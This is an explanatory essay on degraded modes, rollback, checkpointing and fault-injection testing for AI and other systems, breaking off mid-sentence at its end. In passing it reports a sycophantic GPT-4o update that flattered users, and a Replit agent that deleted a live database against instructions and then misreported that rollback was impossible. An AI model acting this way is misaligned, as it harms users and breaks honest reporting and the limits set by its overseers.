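Wrong answers may be a larger problem than outages, but engineers often plan for outages first because a request that times out is obviously lost, while a wrong answer looks much like a right one. Suppose a model is available 99.5% of the time and right 95% of the time when it is available. Out of 10,000 questions, 50 arrive during outages. The model would have got two or three of those wrong anyway, so outages reduce the share of questions answered correctly by about 0.5 percentage points. Wrong answers to the other 9,950 questions reduce it by about 5 points.

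The table compares two remedies. The first is a backup model that runs only during outages and is right 80% of the time. The second sends staff the 10% of questions on which the main model is least confident. Staff are right 95% of the time, and we assume the main model would have been right on 67% of those questions.

| Design | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 9,452 | 498 | 50 |
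| Backup model during outages | 9,492 | 508 | 0 |
| Staff take the least certain tenth | 9,731 | 219 | 50 |

The backup adds 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Even a perfect backup could add only 50 right answers, because it runs only when the main model is down. Sending questions to staff adds 279 right answers, but staff have to answer nearly 1,000 questions.

Counting a system's answers doesn't measure harm. A system with 99.5% availability can be down for about 44 hours a year. Customers can usually come back later, but a hospital might suffer more from losing its system for 44 hours in a row than from scattered mistakes its doctors would catch.

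### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer is using a reduced mode that lasts for a single question. Whether it should do so depends on how likely it is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. Let a right answer gain 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points and no answer score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average

p − c(1 − p)

The expected benefit of answering is positive when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a mistake divided by the benefit of a right answer. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

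Suppose a model is 99% likely to be right on 700 questions, 95% likely on another 200 and 67% likely on the last 100.

| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 500 |
| 90% | 883 | 17 | 100 | 866 | 730 |
| 97% | 693 | 7 | 300 | 686 | 630 |

Raising the threshold to 90% prevents 33 wrong answers and withholds 67 right ones, which is worth doing only when mistakes do serious harm. A threshold of 97% is too high even then. The calculation holds only if the model's confidence is accurate, because confidently wrong answers will pass any threshold.

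Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, to the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 this "hallucination rate" was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate excludes questions answered correctly, so if two models both answered 60% of questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to 24% of all questions, and a rate of 4% to less than 2%.

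A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also gives a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is the better choice if wrong answers do no harm. Carbon is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, so a company choosing a model should estimate that harm before it looks at the rankings.

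### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Declining to answer works because most questions can wait. A lift can also stop safely if its brakes hold, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Engineers therefore distinguish systems that can fail by stopping from those that have to keep running, perhaps with less speed or comfort.

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a design that can serve both. In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. When the system approaches a state from which it might not recover, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes this as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled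 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers needn't do the same job. For example, a learned controller might drive a delivery robot across a busy yard, while the simple one can only brake.

The monitor doesn't have to judge whether a command is a good one. It only has to check that the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose the robot moves at 10 metres per second towards a wall, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It then needs

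10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and in that time the learned controller could at worst accelerate to 10.3 metres per second and cover about 1 metre. Stopping from there takes 10.6 metres, so the monitor has to take over at about 11.6 metres from the wall. If engineers can only guarantee half as much braking, it has to take over at 22.2 metres, even if the learned controller was about to turn away safely.

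A cautious guarantee for the simple controller therefore restricts the complex one. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) loosen this restriction for mobile robots by recalculating the recoverable region as conditions change and choosing among several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another way to avoid needless takeovers, in which the safe side shares information with the complex one.

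Sha argued for a simple backup, whereas voting among varied programs relies on their diversity. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, gives Sha's conclusion that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. Sha assumed that a program's failure rate rises with its complexity and falls with the effort spent on it. Suppose one complex program fails 10% of the time. If the same effort is split equally among three such programs, each fails 27% of the time, and a majority vote among them is wrong 18% of the time even if their failures are independent. A program one tenth as complex, given a third of the effort, would fail 3% of the time.

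Nothing checks the simple backup controller or the monitor, so a mistake in either can make the system unsafe. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex that does not require proving the backup controller safe in advance, though the monitor must still be correct. Before each command, the backup controller generates a series of further commands that would bring the system to safety. The monitor checks the whole series, and if the series fails, the system follows the last one that passed.

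Simplex is harder to apply to language models because engineers can calculate a braking distance but not whether a refund is deserved. A few lines of code can hold every refund above $200 for staff review. That limits the loss from each mistake, but the agent can still pay out many undeserved refunds of $190. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that change a company's cloud systems by requiring each proposed change to pass a gate before it takes effect. The gate strictly enforces the procedure, but its assessment of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

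### When stopping creates a hazard

SAE International, which sets standards for vehicle engineers, defines a minimal-risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a driverless car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. How much stopping reduces the risk depends on where the car stops. A parking space is safer than a hard shoulder, which is safer than a traffic lane.

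Some animals face a similar restriction. On a cold night a hummingbird can enter torpor, in which its temperature and heart rate drop and it uses far less energy. It has to warm up before it can fly, so torpor is safe only on a perch that predators are unlikely to reach.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. However, a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and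 that other drivers had to swerve around them.

The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, later reported that over 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so the SFCTA's figure may count some more than once. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation that had caused the blackout.

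Cars that stop to wait for advice can block a city if hundreds do so at once. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had per car, so this example uses invented figures to show how the problem grows. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote workers, who can each answer 30 requests an hour. If each car normally drives for five hours between requests, staff receive at most 200 requests an hour and can answer 300. In a blackout, each car might need help after half an hour of driving. Staff can still release only 300 cars an hour, and each drives for half an hour before it stops again, so about 150 cars are moving at any time and the other 850 are waiting.

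Doubling the staff would get only another 150 cars moving. If the cars needed help only once every four hours, they would send at most 250 requests an hour and the queue would mostly disappear. Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars need less help. It began giving them more information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights were out. However, this gives remote workers fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

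More staff wouldn't help if the cars couldn't reach them, and the blackout also disrupted mobile networks. A shared cause can thus disable both the normal mode and the one meant to replace it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

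During the blackout, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. This was a much better reduced mode than stopping at an intersection, because it accounted for both where the cars stopped and how many moved at once. The order to park would have helped more before the queue formed, so a sudden rise in requests across the fleet would have been a sensible trigger for it.

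### Leaving a reduced mode too early

During the blackout, many of Waymo's cars stopped when they could have continued, but on freeways in spring 2026, several drove into closed construction zones instead of stopping. After these incidents, Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed freeway driving in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

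On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept running on city streets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

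The suspension is a reduced mode for the whole service, which stopped using the roads where its software had failed and continued on the rest. People had to trigger it because the cars that entered the construction zones hadn't treated them as closed, and a car can't switch to a safer mode for a hazard it doesn't recognise.

Waymo's return to freeways in July shows why the condition for leaving a reduced mode matters. CBS News reports that Waymo had made corrections after the May incidents, but they evidently weren't enough. The DMV will now lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

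Statistics can help to make such a condition precise. Suppose one encounter with a construction zone in 200 used to go wrong. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of 600 encounters in a row without a mistake would be

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Six hundred clean encounters would therefore be fairly good evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 clean encounters. Waymo could stage some of these on a test track, but only if the staged zones are as varied as real ones.

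Whoever decides when to leave a reduced mode also needs to be able to bear the losses from waiting. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told The New York Times that access to airports is a huge part of the value Waymo can gain and that losing freeways is a real problem for that business. A company in that position has a reason to accept weak evidence that a fix works. Leaving the decision to a regulator removes that incentive, but a regulator may wait too long because it loses little by waiting.

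### What NIST and the EU ask for

General rules on AI mention reduced modes but contain little guidance on how to design them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its description of a resilient system includes the ability to degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. Under the framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that doesn't behave as intended.

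Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Redundancy may provide this resilience, and may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't require every system to have a reduced mode.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley, a law firm, identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 15 is in section 2. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time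 to write technical standards. Regulators will presume that a system built to those standards complies with the duties they cover. The Act leaves motor vehicles largely to separate EU rules, so Article 15 won't apply directly to driverless taxis.

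## Restoring and repairing a system after a failure

A reduced mode keeps a service going until someone can bring back full service by restoring a saved state or repairing the damage. No organism can return its whole body to an earlier state, although a cell can repair one strand of its DNA by copying from the other. Organisms also have to keep running while they repair themselves, as when a wound closes. Machines are very good at restoring saved states but still poor at repairing themselves.

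### How often to save

A training run that crashes loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss, but every save takes time. Let C be the time a save takes, T the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses a fraction C/T of the run. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, and this happens once every M. The total fraction lost is

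loss = C/T + T/(2M)

The loss is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero:

T = √(2CM)

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is one every 186 minutes on average. If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

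| Minutes between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 19 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| 120 | 0.8% | 32.3% | 33.1% |

Doubling or halving the best checkpoint interval wastes only another two or three percentage points of training time, so engineers don't need to know the failure rate precisely. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put the average time between Llama 3's failures at 2.78 hours, probably because they include 47 planned interruptions. Using their figure would shorten the best interval from 19 minutes to 18.

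With the best interval between saves, the fraction of time lost is √(2C/M), where C is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. Making saves four times faster therefore halves the loss. Meta's run spent more than 90% of its time training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). By this formula, each save must have paused the run for less than a minute.

*FFTrainer* (2025) explains that saves are slow because a checkpoint is usually too large to write during one training step and because many machines share the network to the disks. ByteDance's software avoids that network by copying each machine's part of the checkpoint into that machine's memory and a second machine's memory when the training network is idle. In Wan and colleagues' tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, a save held up training for at most 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a standard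 method. The software could therefore save at every step while slowing training by less than 1%.

### Clusters that fail every few minutes

Once saving a job's progress takes almost no time, most of the remaining lost time goes to detecting the failure, replacing the machine and restarting. Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts, and a failure in any one can stop the job. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. At that rate, a link would fail about every 26 minutes.

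Meta's engineers describe training at this scale in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The table compares their figures with those for smaller runs.

| Training run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
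| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every GPU | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restarting one group | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

The 12-hour figure is three months divided by the 175 incidents that ByteDance's software resolved, including 20 planned restarts. The 2.6-hour figure is based on an assumed eight GPUs per server. The last two rows are projections. If a restart takes 10 minutes and a failure occurs every 18 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, are spent training.

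Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. The groups train on different data and combine their weight changes after every step. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. To rejoin, the group copies the current weights from a healthy group while the others run the next step. It then contributes a change of zero and applies the combined change like the other groups, so it finishes the step with the same weights. This resembles how a body heals more than an ordinary rollback does, because training continues during the repair.

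They calculate that each failure would stop the whole run for 3 minutes and leave it with 11 of its 12 groups for another 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 3-minute figure assumes that two software fixes work, but they had not yet been retested at full scale. The measured stalls add up to about 4.7 minutes, which would leave 72% of the time for training. The benefit also depends on the failure rate. If servers in a 100,000-GPU job failed only as often as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a failure would occur every 50 minutes, and restarting everything would already leave 80% of the time for training.

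Losing a group also means that some steps use less data. In trials on 256 GPUs, this made the model's progress fluctuate but did no lasting harm.

### Rolling back a released model

Companies can also roll back a model that is already in use, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update, fully released by 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that, among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Automatic tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

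On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a quick, partial fix. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old model and knew from long use how it behaved, so nobody had to understand the fault first. But restoring the old version also removed the update's improvements, and it couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice. It also didn't correct the training method, so the next update could have had the same fault. OpenAI said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking future releases.

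### What an agent can't take back

An agent's actions are harder to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's working text, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. The shop's refund agent shows the difference.

| Action | Way to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | None needed | Nothing |
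| Changing a price | Write the old price back | Orders placed at the wrong price |
| Paying a refund | Ask for the money back | A customer who refuses |
| Emailing a customer | Send a correction | A customer who acted on the first email |

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin was lucky that the system had saved earlier versions of his data. The case also shows that users shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what it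 can undo.

To undo actions in other people's systems, engineers use an idea that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. They called a long transaction made of smaller steps a saga, and paired each step with a compensating action that reverses it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model for some of its compensation work, because the model may invent details during recovery.

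*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) combines compensation with saved states. (Planarians are flatworms that can regrow from a fragment.) Its software periodically saves the agent's local files and running programs. Before the agent changes a row in a remote database, the software records the old values, and it refuses any remote request that it can't reverse. After a rollback, the agent keeps a record of what it tried, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. In tests, the software made system and database tasks take 1 to 3% longer.

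The remote part of the prototype handles only databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If the agent changes a price from $50 to $40 and a manager then sets it to $45, restoring the original $50 would erase the manager's decision. Refusing irreversible requests is safe, but many jobs require an agent to send emails or make payments, so someone has to approve those requests instead.

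Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action, such as a payment. Ordinary software attaches a unique key to each payment so that the bank ignores a second request with the same key. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored agent writes its request again, possibly in different words, so a key based on the original text may not match. The software around the agent therefore needs its own lasting record of completed payments. Most research systems lack such safeguards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

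### One fault in a repair loop

ByteDance's training software follows the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop from IBM's autonomic computing, though Wan and colleagues don't describe it that way. Suppose one GPU in a 24-machine job occasionally miscalculates.

*Monitor.* The software checks the machines every few seconds and watches the training loss, which measures the model's prediction error. The loss becomes "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation.

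In the analysis step, the software stops the job and tests the GPUs and the network. Each machine then runs one training step of a small model on the same input, and the software compares the results bit by bit. The faulty machine passes because its fault is intermittent and doesn't occur during the tests.

If the software can't identify the cause of a failure, it tries a fixed series of remedies. It first restarts the job, because many faults are temporary. If the job fails again, the software restores an earlier version of the engineers' code. If that fails too, it replays the job to find a faulty machine.

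*Execute.* The software replays a smaller version of the job on each of six groups of four machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups, so the software replaces it with a standby machine, loads the checkpoint and returns to monitoring, which will show whether the repair worked. The search succeeds only if the fault reappears in both replays.

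Most repairs end well before the replay. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues found that removing a machine that the live checks had identified resolved 33% of failures, a plain restart resolved 23%, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9%. Only 1% of failures needed the replay.

When a job hangs without an error message, the software removes a whole group of machines, typically eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Finding the faulty machines first would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In one case, the software removed six machines, and engineers tested them for several days to find the two defective ones while training continued. Inflammation involves a similar tradeoff when it damages some healthy tissue around an infection.

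### Software that patches itself

Engineers can replace a failed machine with a working spare, but every copy of a program has the same bugs. *Self-Healing Software Systems* (Bagar, Khanda and Naqvi, 2025) presents a prototype that tries to correct the program. It compares the prototype's logs to pain signals, its language model to the brain and its repair program to the immune system.

When a test fails, the prototype sends Codex, an OpenAI model, the error log and the last ten code changes. Codex proposes a patch, which the prototype applies to a separate copy of the program and tests. If the patch fails, the prototype tries again, up to three times, and then alerts a developer.

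| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Simple, local bugs repaired | 85–90% |
| Bugs that depend on the program's purpose or several files | about 40–50% |
| Patches that caused new faults | 5% |
| Time to a working program | 15 minutes, against 45 by hand |

The 15- and 45-minute times are weak evidence because Bagar and colleagues planted the bugs themselves and label the times "example values". Coding models have also improved greatly since then. The prototype's mistakes are more instructive than its success rates. It attributed a network delay to a database query. In a payment program, it corrected a syntax error by changing where a loop ended, which broke the handling of transactions. A patch like this can pass every test if none of them covers what it broke.

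*Bio-inspired Agentic Self-healing Framework for Resilient Distributed Computing Continuum Systems* (Saleh, Donta and colleagues, 2026) copies the stages of wound healing more closely. A wound clots, becomes inflamed, fills with new tissue and slowly strengthens. In the framework, agents first move work away from a computer that has stopped responding, as a clot stops bleeding. They then read its logs and draw a graph of possible causes. Other agents follow the paths through the graph and propose remedies. The framework adds more of these agents while the proposals score poorly, and it stores the best explanation for later use.

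Saleh and colleagues tried four OpenAI models on stored logs from five computer systems. The process took 27 seconds to more than 20 minutes, depending mostly on the model. With GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller models, 31.8% of the proposals on one set of logs could have made matters worse. The rate was zero for all four models on three of the five sets.

The logs were recordings, so the times measure how long the system took to reach an answer, not how long it took to restore a service. One set consisted largely of failed logins, including attempts to guess passwords, and a server that refuses those is working correctly. Saleh and colleagues also didn't compare their system with another, so the results can't show that the stages of wound healing help. Stopping the harm before looking for the cause is good practice, but engineers and doctors already do it.

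### Switching off a corrupted block

A flipped bit in a model's weights is easy to repair if engineers have a clean copy. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, also studied what to do without one. Their method scales what each block of layers adds to the model's running total:

new total = old total + α × block's output

The method sets α, which is normally 1, to eight values between 0.6 and 1.4 for each block in turn, and measures how much the model's prediction error changes. Adjusting α for a healthy block barely changes the error. For a corrupted block, the error rises sharply when α goes up and falls when α goes down. The block with the largest total change is probably the corrupted one, and 64 test questions were enough to identify it.

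The repair is to set α to zero, which switches the whole block off.

| Model | Accuracy before the fault | After one flipped bit | After switching off the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

Switching off a block is more like amputation than healing. The model can still work without it because neighbouring blocks have partly similar functions. Karamat and colleagues tested four blocks in each model, using bits that an attack method had selected for the harm that flipping them would do. A random flip that lowers accuracy by a few points would probably be harder to locate, and switching off the affected block could do more damage than the fault.

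When a clean copy of the model is available, the method compares its internal values with those of the damaged model to find the damaged part, then replaces only that part. This restored full accuracy every time. Reloading the whole copy would usually be simpler for models of this size, but finding the damaged part first saves more when the model is very large or the connection to storage is slow.

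### A robot that learns to limp

Some robots can recover from damage without diagnosing it. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that found a new way to walk in less than two minutes after researchers damaged it. They tested five kinds of damage, including a missing leg.

Before the damage, a computer simulated the intact robot and built a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. The gaits differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. After the damage, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its actual speed. It then updated the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. It repeated this until its best measured speed was at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

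Suppose the gait expected to be fastest should reach 30 centimetres per second but reaches only 4. Similar gaits probably use the missing leg too, so the robot lowers their expected speeds and tries a very different gait. If that gait reaches 24 and no other has an expected speed above 26, the robot stops searching, because 24 is more than 90% of 26.

Unlike Ashby's homeostat, which searched blindly, the robot has a map that lets it skip thousands of bad gaits. It compensates for the broken leg, as an injured dog does by limping, without working out which leg is broken or repairing it. This works only if the map contains a gait that suits the damage.

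In 2015 the researchers tested each gait separately, which wouldn't suit a robot alone in a damaged building. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) let a damaged robot learn while it walked around obstacles towards its goal. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2023) built complex movements out of simpler ones. In its hardest maze tests, a damaged robot needed 20% fewer actions in simulation, and 43% fewer in the physical world, than with the best earlier methods.

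### When recovery fails

A saved state may already contain the fault, because some GPUs miscalculate without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while the company was training its Gemini models. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to values above 10 million.

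If engineers notice such an error after eight hours and the run saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes, the last 25 checkpoints contain it. A run that keeps only its ten latest checkpoints has no clean one left. Keeping one checkpoint a day for a month would solve this at modest cost, though going back a day loses a day's work. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, shows whether a checkpoint changed in storage, but not whether the weights were already wrong when the software saved them.

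Agents have the same problem with their plans. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to analyse the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agents to their state just before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief or other wrong information. For example, a team that noticed it was in a loop would change its next action but keep the belief that had caused the loop, and then enter a different one. These findings come only from the records, and nobody reran the agents to check them.

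A repair can also hide the cause of a failure. Restarting a program every night keeps a memory leak from crashing it, so nobody looks for the leak until heavier use crashes the program before the next restart. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a worse case in a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, a content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. People labelling the failures blamed one of the other agents in 21 of the 25. Recovery software should therefore record every restart and substitute answer, and alert someone when either becomes more frequent.

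Restarts can continue forever without progress. If a bug crashes a run 15 minutes after each start and the first save comes at 19 minutes, the run will repeat the same 15 minutes until someone intervenes. A limit on retries prevents this, and the limit can be low. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary and a restart clears a temporary one 90% of the time. After one failed restart, the chance that the fault is temporary is 29%. After two it is 4%, and after three 0.4%. By then the software should try a different remedy or call a person.

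## Testing degradation and recovery by injecting faults

Retry limits, reduced modes and rollbacks all depend on assumptions about how a system will fail. Waiting for real failures is a slow way to check these assumptions, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers can instead cause a fault on demand and repeat it as often as they like. For example, Netflix's Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down servers to check that the rest of the system can replace them, according to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018). Netflix does this in its live service, but an agent that pays refunds should first be tested on a copy of the shop's systems.

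Testing the model, its tools and its recovery software together can reveal problems that flipping bits inside the model would miss.

### A protocol for the whole system

Suppose the shop collects 400 past requests and has staff agree on the right outcome for each. It first measures how many the agent gets right without faults. It should do this twice, once without the fault-injection software and once with it installed but idle, because software that sits between an agent and its tools can itself cause problems. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Their agents completed 93 to 100% of tasks without the software and 95 to 100% with it idle, so the idle software did no visible harm.

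Test results depend heavily on which faults are injected. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates faults that produce an error message from silent ones, in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer. It also separates faults that affect one call from those that last. The table shows the average share of faults that nine models recovered from when a prompt had warned them that tools might fail. Recovery could mean retrying, finding another tool, or stopping sensibly when no other tool existed.

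| | Affects one call | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible wrong answer | 28% | 18% |

Testing only brief timeouts would make an agent look more reliable than it is, and so would mentioning faults in its instructions. When silent faults affected one call, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks if the prompt warned of faults and 7% if it didn't. If the agent won't get such a warning in deployment, the test should leave it out.

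Testers can use incident records to estimate how common each injected fault should be. Iannillo and colleagues built their mixture of faults from problem reports about 1,774 public tool servers. Of the faults they could use, 91% were permanent and 71% produced an explicit error. Because people seldom report faults that go away by themselves, Iannillo and colleagues treat this mixture as a stress test, not a forecast of normal operation.

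A test needs several fault doses, including zero, to show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. A fault rate per call can also be misleading when agents make different numbers of calls. If each call independently has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes ten calls meets at least one fault in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of its runs, while an agent that makes two calls does so in 36%.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the true success rate is 80% before a fault and 74% afterwards. With 100 independent tasks in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, too large to reliably distinguish the drop from chance. With 400 tasks in each condition, it falls to about 3. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces it further. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that holds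 every tool response constant except one, so a developer can change the agent and rerun it against the identical fault.

Testers also need to record whether each fault occurred. In 12% of Iannillo and colleagues' fault-injection runs, no fault occurred, often because the agent never called a tool. One agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding the fault-injection runs in which no fault occurred raised the measured loss from 60% to 67%.

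Finally, the shop should reserve some types of fault until the design is finished. Engineers who see the agent fail on a timeout will improve how it handles timeouts, and a second timeout test then measures how well that fix works. Testing with a fault they haven't prepared for gives better evidence of how the agent will handle other unexpected faults. This works only once, because any change they make after seeing the result turns the reserved faults into ordinary test cases.

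### Measuring the fall and the recovery

Let B be the score before the fault, L the lowest score and F the final one. Then

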